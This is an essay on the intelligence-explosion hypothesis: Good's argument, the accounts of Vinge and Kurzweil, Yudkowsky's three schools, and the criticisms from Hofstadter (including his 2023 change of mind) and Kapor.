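# Objections to the intelligence-explosion hypothesis: Hofstadter, Kapor, and the charges of hype and faith

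## The intelligence-explosion claim and its versions

The intelligence-explosion hypothesis holds that machines able to improve their own design could set off runaway growth in intelligence, with each generation designing a better one faster than the last did. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in 1965. Since about 2000, people who know computing well have criticized it, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus. Some critics dispute the engineering. Others say that the hypothesis is exaggerated, that it is untestable, that it suits the companies selling AI, or that it is a religious belief presented in technical terms.

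Both sides often argue about "the singularity", a looser term for a rupture caused by technology. People use it for at least three claims, which depend on different arguments, so one can be wrong without the others being wrong.

### Good's argument

The idea is older than Good's paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it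 was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than any previous development in any science. He guessed the date would be 1978.

Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument into a few lines. Its steps are these:

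1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and could design better ones still.

Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

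The step from "a better designer than people" to "able to design something better than itself" requires some intermediate reasoning. People designed the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, so it should be able to beat their best design, which is the machine itself. That is persuasive, but it yields only one more generation and no timetable. The premises don't fix how large each gain is or how long it takes, and a series of improvements can go on forever while each one comes later and is smaller than the last. Good wrote "unquestionably" despite this gap. The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument premise by premise in 2010.

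The argument is also conditional on a machine that nobody has built yet. Good knew this premise could be challenged, and reported that B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good accepted this economic objection for a machine of merely ordinary ability, but he thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost, a figure for which he gave no derivation.

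He started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that the value could be positive or negative. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Both of his dates have passed, which counts against his judgement of how soon the first machine would arrive but doesn't affect his conditional claim.

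### Vinge's horizon and Kurzweil's curve

The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" to the discussion, briefly in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and then at length in a paper for a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people merging with their machines through better interfaces, or from biologists finding ways to improve the brain.

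Vinge called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working there. Science-fiction writers had already met the problem, as their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge thought the wall was real because minds can differ in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight. People would compare to a strongly superhuman mind roughly as the dog compares to them. This is the *prediction horizon*, the claim that people cannot foresee events after machines become more intelligent than they are.

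Vinge quoted Good with approval and called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity, so his paper contains both the feedback loop and the prediction horizon. Still, either could occur without the other. A single superhuman machine that never designed a successor would be enough to create a prediction horizon, and a feedback loop might in principle lead to an outcome that people could foresee.

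In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued from the historical record that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially. In his account, each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, supplies the methods for the next. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more resources, which raises the growth rate itself. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, but he argued that a new method then takes over and growth continues.

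His best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. He thought the growth in computing would continue anyway, because he counted Moore's law as already the fifth method to sustain it. He estimated that the rate of progress in technology generally doubled about every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

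Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extended the curve back to the origin of life. He plotted the milestones in fifteen published lists of key events and found that the intervals between them shrank steadily towards the present. The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because their compilers all live in the present and know recent history in the most detail. The book defines the Singularity as a future period in which change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates will stay finite, and that growth will seem infinite, as in a mathematical singularity, only to people who have not enhanced their minds. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he expects AI to do everything a human being can do by 2029 and places the Singularity in 2045, when he expects people to have merged with the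 intelligence they created.

Good's loop also appears in Kurzweil's book, as one item in a long list of principles. Critics had told Kurzweil that progress must slow once it outruns human comprehension. He replies that machines will by then be improving their own designs, which will keep the trend going. He therefore uses the loop to explain why an existing trend will continue, whereas Good expected it to set off an explosion. Kurzweil also disagrees with Vinge about seeing past the event horizon. He finds this hard, "although not impossible", and a good part of his book describes life beyond it.

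### Where the claims conflict

Yudkowsky (2007) drew these lines most sharply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and himself a leading advocate of the intelligence explosion, sorted singularity talk into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one:

- **Accelerating Change** (Kurzweil). Core: technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Strong: change follows smooth curves, so that forecasters can date new inventions, AI included, with fair precision.
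- **Event Horizon** (Vinge). Core: minds that improve on human intelligence will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Strong: that future is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence Explosion** (Good and Yudkowsky). Core: technology that improves intelligence closes a loop, because intelligence is the source of technology. Strong: the loop runs away, and rapidly produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones.

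Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which holds that nobody can make predictions about that period. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, since minds running at the speed of transistors would outpace Moore's law. Yudkowsky also complained that careless readers kept inventing a fourth meaning, a geek religion in which some nerds expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing". Although he was defending his own side, the distinctions are sound.

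The differences between these versions matter for judging objections. One familiar objection is that exponential trends end. If chips stopped improving and no successor technology appeared, Kurzweil's law would be false, because it requires that each exhausted method be replaced by another. Good's argument would survive because it doesn't assume a trend. It needs one sufficiently capable machine, which might find better software for existing chips. The stall could delay the building of that machine, perhaps by a long time, but this counts only against predictions of when it will be built. Vinge would lose the dates he took from hardware trends but keep his reasons for thinking that superhuman minds are hard to foresee. It is just as possible that some limit on how well machines can design machines would stop Good's loop while progress under human direction stayed on Kurzweil's curve for years.

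### Self-improvement that falls short of an explosion

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process by which an AI system builds or improves its successor, which does the same in turn. It may or may not run away. In the 1962 essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating languages and writing uninspired poetry at great speed, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. Vinge described a scenario in which hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work that kept it rising, and the world has very powerful computers but no runaway self-improvement.

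In his strong claim, Yudkowsky compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … improvements. The series adds up to 2 if *k* is 0.5 and to 10 if *k* is 0.9. In both cases the machine improves itself recursively, but the process dies out. The total grows without bound, until physical limits intervene, only if *k* is at least 1. Evidence that AI systems help to build better AI systems therefore shows that the loop exists, but not how large *k* is.

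Researchers who model AI progress usually frame the question in terms of *returns to research*, written *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A simple version assumes that hardware stays fixed and that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to the efficiency of its software. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. If *r* is 2, the research workforce becomes four times as productive with each doubling, so the next one takes half as long and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce becomes only about 1.4 times as productive, so the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long. Progress then continues without end but keeps slowing down. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where doublings come at a steady pace.

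Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology, or chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first, and its delays are the shortest because they come from training new models. Chip production will probably come last and has the longest delays because it requires building factories. A software loop too weak to cause an explosion by itself might still cause one when combined with better chips, or with better chips and more factories. So a critic who shows that software research has steeply diminishing returns has ruled out the fastest kind of explosion but not the slower kinds.

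Versions of the claim also differ on how fast the change would happen and where. The economist Robin Hanson debated both questions with Yudkowsky in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. Both expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky argued that one system improving itself would drive a sudden jump, while Hanson argued that the process would be more gradual and spread across many systems.

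### Other terms in the dispute

Critics can object that advocates who use the word "intelligence" have projected human test scores onto machines. To avoid this objection, Muehlhauser (2012), in a paper on the evidence for an explosion, adopted Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Optimising here means steering the world towards what the agent prefers, across many kinds of problem. Under this definition, a machine can become more intelligent without becoming more like a person.

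Critics who call the hypothesis a faith or a sales pitch are usually offering a *debunking argument*, which challenges a belief by pointing to why people hold it rather than to evidence about whether it is true. An argument that executives forecast an explosion because the forecast raises money, for example, is about the executives' motives and doesn't show whether the self-improvement loop can run away. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the thing being studied influences which people or cases are observed. For example, a survey that asks AI researchers how important AI will be reaches people who may have chosen the field because they already thought it important. A *capabilities index* combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, which analysts use to track the rate of progress.

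### Chronology

- **2000:** Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired*; Hofstadter's symposium at Stanford
- **2001:** Kurzweil, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*
- **2002:** Kapor's bet with Kurzweil
- **2005:** Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*
- **2007:** Yudkowsky on the three schools; Vinge's talk "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"
- **2008:** Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky
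- **2010:** Chalmers's analysis
- **2012:** Drew McDermott's reply to Chalmers
- **2017:** Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*
- **2023:** Hofstadter's change of mind
- **2026:** technology executives' announcements of the singularity

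## Hofstadter's objections and his change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter publicly doubted the singularity for more than twenty years, but in 2023 he gave up his main reason for doubting it. He teaches cognitive science at Indiana University and won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on how a self can arise from matter that has none. He objected to Ray Kurzweil's predicted dates for machine intelligence, to the curves Kurzweil based them on, and to books that mixed good ideas with bad ones, but he never argued that machine intelligence was impossible. His change of mind undermines some of these objections but not others.

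### The objections up to 2008

Hofstadter took up the subject around 1999, when Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and began by bringing the proponents together in public. He organised a free event at Stanford for 1 April 2000, which Callison-Burch announced on the technology site Slashdot in *Spiritual Robots Symposium*. The speakers were to discuss whether computers would outstrip people "intellectually and spiritually" within a few decades. They included Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Bill Joy, whose warning about such machines had just appeared in *Wired*.

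Hofstadter set out his philosophical reservations in an essay, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity". In May 2006 he spoke directly after Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit, again at Stanford. An audience member who reported on the day in *Is the singularity near?* counted Hofstadter among the less hostile sceptics and thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The writer saw little science so far in Kurzweil's ideas, but allowed that Kurzweil might be the most rigorous speaker there apart from one roboticist. According to another blogger's summary of the talk, *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, Hofstadter doubted the short timescales, the promises of immortality and the hockey-stick curves, but he also worried that mainstream scientists were ignoring the core ideas and had found no serious arguments against them.

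This is a large concession from a sceptic, because if nobody has a serious argument against an idea, nobody is yet entitled to dismiss it, and Hofstadter didn't claim to have supplied one. He told *American Scientist* in 2007 that he found the world of the singularity's advocates unsavoury in many ways, but got involved because he thought they were suggesting something very confusing that somebody had to sort out. He said the books of Kurzweil and Moravec mixed solid ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that they were like good food and dog excrement run through a blender. He added that both men were intelligent, which made the sorting harder.

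This complaint is useful to readers of the books. Kurzweil's figures on the falling price of computing are good data, but a reader who has checked them may extend the same trust to a later chapter on living forever, which needs quite different support. The complaint doesn't specify which ideas are good and which are bad, however. *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following ''I am a Strange Loop''* (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008) is the best source for that. It records a conversation from September 2007 and was published in English the next year.

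When the interviewers asked about Kurzweil's plan for immortality, Hofstadter explained that trillions of tiny robots would swim through the blood vessels of a person's brain and report how every neuron connects to the others. Engineers would feed this table of connections into a program that simulates firing neurons, and the person would then exist again in a machine. Hofstadter noticed that the plan makes cognitive science unnecessary, since nobody has to understand a mind to copy one. He had no objection in principle, since he believed that a soul, by which he meant an "I" and nothing religious, is a pattern that can exist in different materials. He did object that a mind would go crazy without a rich world and other minds around it, though he granted that Kurzweil's crowded virtual worlds were an answer to this.

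Hofstadter's main disagreement was about timing. When asked how long Kurzweil's vision would take to come true, he said "Centuries, at least", then added that he didn't know and was no futurologist. He said he couldn't be sure whether machines would ever match human intelligence, but he supposed that they eventually would.

Hofstadter also speculated about motives. He thought Kurzweil was terrified of dying and that his desperate hopes clouded his scientific judgement. He said Moravec, Vernor Vinge and others struck him as overgrown teenage science-fiction addicts, and he called their vision selfish and repugnant. The last remark is a moral judgement, and the others are debunking arguments. These remarks give a reader reason to check Kurzweil's reasoning with extra care, especially where he predicts that immortality will arrive within his own lifetime, but they can't replace that check. They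 also have no bearing on I. J. Good, whose argument for an intelligence explosion didn't promise eternal life.

In these statements Hofstadter did not dispute Good's conditional claim. He thought machines could in principle rival human intelligence, but he put this so far in the future that he wasn't worried about it. His timescale objection therefore applies to the dated forecasts of Kurzweil and Vinge, and leaves open what such machines would do once they existed.

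### Why an exponential curve has no knee

Kurzweil often writes about the "knee of the curve", the point where exponential growth stops looking flat and starts looking explosive, and he places the present near it. Hofstadter told the 2006 audience that an exponential curve has no knee. In the Hacker News discussion *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* (msg, 2008), a commenter who had been in the hall recalled the remark with delight and explained that anyone can move the knee by rescaling the axes.

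The mathematics supports him. On an ordinary chart, the curve of a quantity that doubles every year stays close to the bottom for most of the chart's width and shoots up at the right. If the bend is defined as the point where the curve reaches a tenth of its final height, it always lies about 3.3 years before the right-hand edge, because ten is about 2 to the power 3.3. The bend therefore falls in 1946 on a chart that runs to the start of 1950, and in 1996 on a chart of the same quantity that runs to the start of 2000. On the later chart, the curve looks flat around 1946.

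If the quantity is 2^*t* in year *t*, then *s* years later it is 2^*s* × 2^*t*. Moving the chart forward by *s* years multiplies every height by 2^*s*, and rescaling the vertical axis by the same factor restores the original picture. People who plot the curve up to their own day will therefore see the bend just behind them, whatever the date. If they use a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height, they will see a straight line.

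Another commenter on Hacker News thought it obvious that the knee is where the slope hits 1. A curve of the form *A* × 2^*t* has slope *A* × ln 2 × 2^*t*, which equals 1 only when *t* = −log₂(*A* × ln 2). But *A*, the starting value, depends on the unit, so changing units moves the "knee" even though the computers stay the same. If *A* is in calculations per second and *t* is in years, counting thousands of calculations instead makes *A* a thousand times smaller and moves the knee about ten years later. Counting billions moves it about thirty years later. Measuring time in months adds another 3.6 years, since a slope of 1 per month is twelve times as steep as a slope of 1 per year.

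A better reply in the discussion is to choose units that mean something to you and keep the knee that results. This is reasonable if there is good reason to think a certain level matters, such as the computing power of a human brain for $1,000. The date when the curve crosses that level is then a fact about the world, whatever the scale of the chart. With yearly doubling, the date is also fairly robust: if the estimate of the brain's power is ten times too low, the crossing comes only 3.3 years later than predicted. But the reason for picking that level has to come from knowledge of brains and programs, not from the bend in the curve.

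So the argument undermines only the impression a chart can give that history has been quiet until now and is about to explode. It doesn't dispute the growth itself. A quantity that doubles every year still grows about a thousandfold in ten years. The argument also doesn't apply to the runaway form of Good's loop, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Such growth is faster than exponential and can have a special date.

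### Kurzweil's charts of history

Kurzweil's chart of milestones since the origin of life has a similar problem. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that descends towards today.

In his 2006 essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, pointed out that a chart of this kind leads to the present no matter when someone draws it. On a logarithmic axis, every factor of ten takes up the same width, so the stretch from a billion to 100 million years ago is as wide as the stretch from 100 years ago to ten. Anyone who lists a few events for each stretch will produce the line automatically. For example, events 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago are separated by gaps of 500, 250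 and 125 years, each half the time from the earlier event to today. A scholar in the year 1000 who knew the deep past as well as we do, and remembered recent centuries in more detail than remote ones, could have drawn the same line ending in that year.

The older milestones don't help distinguish between these two endings. Moving the end of the line by 1,000 years changes the distance to an event a million years ago by 0.1 percent, which is less than the width of the dot. All the evidence that the line ends near our time therefore lies in the last few points, where the compiler's choice of events matters most. Read literally, the chart also puts the end of the series on the day from which Kurzweil measured, because gaps that shrink in constant proportion add up to a finite total, as 500 + 250 + 125 + … adds up to 1,000. But Kurzweil himself puts the Singularity at 2045, forty years after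 the book.

Kurzweil defended the chart by saying that his fifteen lists came from different sources. This is a good response to the charge that he chose the events to fit, because other people had chosen them. But it doesn't address Kelly's objection, since all the compilers looked back from the same moment.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who had worked with such lists of milestones, drew the opposite conclusion from them. He argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, and that an exponential is only the early part of that curve. In the standard version, a quantity *N* with a ceiling *K* grows at its full exponential rate multiplied by (1 − *N*/*K*). It grows at 99 per cent of the full rate when it is at one per cent of the ceiling, and at 90 per cent when it is at ten per cent, which in noisy data is indistinguishable from an exponential. At half the ceiling, the relative rate has fallen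 by half and the absolute gains are at their largest, after which they shrink. Modis fitted a curve of this shape to the milestones and found the present near the middle, which would mean that people alive now have seen the fastest change there will be.

Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves, but he expects a successor to take over from each one, as he does with Moore's law. Computing has gone through five successive methods, which is decent evidence that a sixth will come but weak evidence that the succession will never end. The whole sequence might have a ceiling. The data so far fit either view, because an exponential and an S-curve differ visibly only after the S-curve's midpoint.

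The physicist Jonathan Huebner used a different measure in 2005. He took some 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By his count, innovation per person peaked in 1873 and had fallen ever since. Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and no real measure of innovation. That objection is fair, but it also applies to the fifteen lists on which he rests his own law of history. Huebner's ratio is weaker as a reply to Kurzweil because it measures how productive each person is more than how fast technology as a whole is advancing. The world's population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovation per person could have fallen a long way while the total number of innovations held steady or rose.

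Other critics used evidence from outside the catalogues. Reason (2007) reported that at a later Singularity Summit, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, said world output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century. That figure fits output per person better than total output. At that pace, output doubles about every 44 years. Norvig said life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that he generally had information technology in mind when he projected acceleration, and that output figures ignore how much better products have become. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a new low-end iMac cost $1,149.

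The second reply is reasonable for economic output, since a cheaper and far better computer may add very little to the measured figure. But it doesn't apply to life expectancy, which is measured in years and doesn't have this problem. The first reply is a large concession, because Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was supposed to cover technological progress in general. If the law holds only for information technology, it only summarizes how one group of industries has behaved, and the trend will last as long as its causes do. Hofstadter makes much the same point when he complains about hockey sticks.

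### A mind too deep to copy soon

Hofstadter based his own estimate of centuries on his picture of the mind rather than on a curve. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it also had general intelligence, in which case it might sometimes prefer talking about poetry to playing chess. He was thinking of computers as he had known them since about 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. He saw artificial intelligence as the art of making such rigid systems behave as if they were fluid.

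In 2007 Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder asked Hofstadter whether the slow progress of AI had disappointed him. He said it had not disappointed him at all. He would have been extremely upset if researchers had come anywhere near human intelligence in thirty years, because it would have made him fear that "our minds and souls were not deep". He named Chopin, Einstein, Ella Fitzgerald and Helen Keller among the people whose depth he admired, and he hated to think that the computers of the day could even approximate it. He considered his pessimism about machines a form of optimism about people, and he thought Kurzweil's optimism reflected a deeply pessimistic view of the human mind.

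Hofstadter reasoned that human-level AI must be far away because human minds are deep and nobody reproduces something deep in a few decades. It follows that if the machines arrive early, human minds were not deep after all. Hofstadter accepted this in advance, which is to his credit, since few sceptics say so plainly what would prove them wrong. It also meant that he badly wanted human-level AI to be far away. He had said that fear of death clouded Kurzweil's judgement, and a critic could say that fear of seeing humanity cheapened clouded his own. That would have been no better an argument against Hofstadter's estimate of "centuries" than his remark was against Kurzweil's date of 2045.

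Hofstadter's fear predated the language models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, once his doctoral student, opens her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* with a meeting at Google in May 2014. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who was leading machine-intelligence work there, had invited Hofstadter to speak to a group of the company's AI researchers, and Hofstadter told them he was terrified. Chess had shaken him first, after the program Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions. He was more disturbed by a program the composer David Cope had written, which produced new pieces in the style of past composers. When Hofstadter had a pianist play one of its mazurkas and a little-known one by Chopin to an audience at a leading music school, most of the faculty mistook the program's piece for the Chopin.

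As Mitchell tells it, Hofstadter's fear puzzled the engineers, who were used to worries that AI might become too clever or fall into the wrong hands. He was afraid that intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce, and that what he valued most in people would turn out to be a bag of tricks. At the time, long before his reversal, he still thought the tricks had limits, but he had begun to fear that he was wrong.

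In the following years he argued in public that the limits were real. In a Q&A with *Quartz* at the age of 72, he said that AI was far from intelligent. In 2018 he tested Google's translation program for *The Atlantic* and concluded that it processed words without understanding anything they referred to. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released two years before, was clueless about its own cluelessness. He gave examples from sessions in which he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it absurd questions. They asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it answered October 2016.

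Hofstadter's test was clever and revealed a real fault in GPT-3's default behavior, but he concluded too much from it. It did not show that the model was unable to tell sense from nonsense. GPT-3 continued text in the manner of what came before, and a list of quiz questions implies that each has an answer. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong that month, showed that the model would pick out many absurd questions if the instructions mentioned that some might be nonsense.

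### The reversal of 2023

A year later he had changed his mind. In mid-2023 he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected anything even remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years to come close to the human level, and he had never imagined machines overtaking people. Now he thought that machines might very soon be far more intelligent than people, although they still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent yet. When people asked what he meant by "soon", part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

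His most careful reason was about meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that generated random sentences by picking a path through a grammar and filling the slots with random words. Some of the results were funny and a few sounded almost sensible, but the words did not correspond to anything in the world. He had concluded from this that symbols acquire meaning when they track real things systematically and coherently over a long time. He now thought ChatGPT's words did this to a great extent, despite glaring errors such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd. By his own standard, he had to grant the system some meaning, and therefore ideas and thinking, and with thinking some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the systems were.

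His other reason was surprise at how simple the machinery was. He observed that signals in the neural networks behind these systems travel only from input to output, and he would never have believed that such a network could produce deep thinking. He was right about how a language model produces each word, but the model then adds that word to its input and runs again, which creates a loop through the text, outside the network itself. Even with this loop, the machinery is much simpler than the tangled self-referring loops Hofstadter had used to explain the human self. He came to the painful conclusion that the mind might not be as complex and mysterious as he had imagined.

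The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) made a related observation three years later in *LLMs and self-referentiality*. He and many other young readers had learned from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence, and hence of AI. By 2026, he judged, AI systems outperformed most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and nobody had needed to build self-reference into them. The systems could talk about themselves, and about Gödel's theorem, better than most people, but only as a by-product. Aaronson doesn't count feeding each generated word back into the model as self-reference, though others could. He is also describing what readers took from the book, which may be simpler than what Hofstadter meant. Still, engineers did not have to add the ingredient that was supposed to take so long to find.

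Hofstadter still disliked the technology. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in July 2023, weeks after the podcast, he called language models repellent and a threat to humanity, partly because they flood the world with fakery. He had changed his mind about how capable the machines were becoming, but he still thought it would be a disaster if people let machines think and write for them.

Hofstadter has since gone further. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, the science journalist John Horgan (2025) asked him whether he took seriously the idea of an approaching Singularity, an intelligence explosion that would change everything. Hofstadter replied that it was "very possible". He wasn't sure and could give no time frame, but he was very frightened. He compared humanity to a driver who enters a bank of fog and presses harder on the accelerator as it thickens.

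He also told Horgan about an essay he wrote in about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether the machines that succeed us would count as "us" in the way that our great-great-grandchildren will. A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to change it again, to 2033. The 2093 title is hard to reconcile with his 2007 answer of "centuries, at least", although a title is not a forecast and that answer was about copying human minds as well as building artificial ones. Still, the change to 2093 suggests that his confidence in a distant date had weakened long before ChatGPT. He likewise told Kim that certain systems had begun to give him pause some twenty years earlier.

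In May 2026 Hofstadter published "Is there an 'I' in AI?" in a Royal Society journal. *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, a Substack essay by kwnorton, discusses the paper at length. She says she wrote the essay with the help of AI, so her quotations deserve some caution. By her account, Hofstadter argues again that words mean things in the world if they behave like those things. She reports that he admits, with dismay, that today's models already do something rather like passing the Turing test much of the time. She also reports his fear that a genuine "I" could exist in a machine fairly soon, "perhaps even by 2033", the year he had mentioned to Horgan.

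The same paper, as kwnorton reports it, also describes blunders that renew Hofstadter's doubt that the models have concepts at all. When someone asked a model how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail, it gave a sensible order but then wrote that the sharp tip of the upright nail would stop the nail from rolling off. Another model, which Melanie Mitchell had tested, suggested balancing a full glass of water on a marshmallow. Hofstadter calls his doubt "a huge relief". He still hopes that the models have no concepts, although he now expects that they do.

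### What the reversal withdraws

Hofstadter had argued that human-level AI was centuries away because human minds are so deep. When machines came much closer than he had thought possible, he gave up that timescale and, as his argument required, concluded that minds are less deep than he had believed. Anyone who still cites him for the view that human-level AI is centuries away is citing a position he abandoned in 2023.

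Hofstadter's new forecast was no better founded than his old one. He said that part of him expected five years and another part twenty, and he based 2033 on alarm rather than calculation. His testimony is valuable because he had thought about the question for sixty years, strongly wanted to find the machines shallow, and changed his view anyway. It shows that one respected reason for expecting a long wait has failed, though other reasons might still be good.

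Hofstadter's change of mind doesn't weaken his objections to Kurzweil's charts. An exponential curve has no knee, however Hofstadter feels about AI, and Kurzweil's line through the milestones of history still ends at the time it was drawn. If machines pass human intelligence by 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, he will have been right about the date, but the two charts will still have been poor evidence for it. Hofstadter's complaint that Kurzweil mixes good ideas with bad ones also stands, because capable language models support one part of what Kurzweil wrote but not his prediction of nanorobots that map a living brain. Hofstadter's remark about Kurzweil's fear of death is as strong as it was in 2007. It is a reason for caution about Kurzweil's promises of immortality, but it proves nothing about machines.

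Hofstadter's call for serious examination has become more urgent. He made it when he believed there were centuries left to carry it out. He told Kim that he could imagine humanity handing over to its successors over hundreds of years without much harm, but that the prospect of this happening in a few years terrified him.

Hofstadter's current view of the intelligence explosion itself is less clear. When Horgan asked him about it in those terms, he called it very possible, but explained that humanity might end up like cockroaches or amoebas, having designed its own evolutionary successors. In 2023 he had used the cockroach to make Vinge's point about the prediction horizon, saying that machines would become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Both comparisons describe humanity being overtaken, without involving Good's feedback loop. Human engineers with growing budgets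 and faster chips were mostly responsible for the acceleration that frightened Hofstadter in chess, Go, translation and conversation.

The failure of Hofstadter's depth premise might support both sides. If thinking emerges from simple networks trained at very large scale, Good's first ultraintelligent machine is nearer than Hofstadter supposed. But if scale mattered most, a machine cleverer than its designers may gain less from its cleverness than Good expected, because it will still need chips and power stations, which take time to build. Hofstadter's question about who "we" will be applies whether humanity's successors arrive in a sudden explosion or engineers build them gradually over a century.

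## Kapor's charge of a religious impulse and his bet against Kurzweil

Mitch Kapor went further than Hofstadter by calling Kurzweil's singularity a religious idea and betting money against one of Kurzweil's dates. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists Kapor, a co-founder of Lotus, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation, among the sceptics. His essay for the bet contains a much better argument than his remark about religion, which critics of the singularity like to quote.

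### The remark in *Fortune*

*The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), a profile of Kurzweil in *Fortune*'s issue of 14 May 2007, quotes Kapor as saying of Kurzweil's theories, "It's intelligent design for the IQ 140 people." Kapor added that the idea of a coming point at which everything becomes unimaginably different was "fundamentally, in my view, driven by a religious impulse". He said that no numbers could hide this from him, though Kurzweil was very good at having "a lot of curves that point up to the right".

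Intelligent design is the doctrine that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved and must have been designed. In December 2005 a federal judge in Pennsylvania had ruled that it was religion and that a school district could not present it in science lessons, so *Fortune*'s readers would have understood the insult. Critics accused its supporters of choosing their conclusion for religious reasons and then collecting technical arguments for it, and Kapor accused Kurzweil of the same thing. The phrase "IQ 140" implies that clever people do this too, perhaps with more elaborate arguments.

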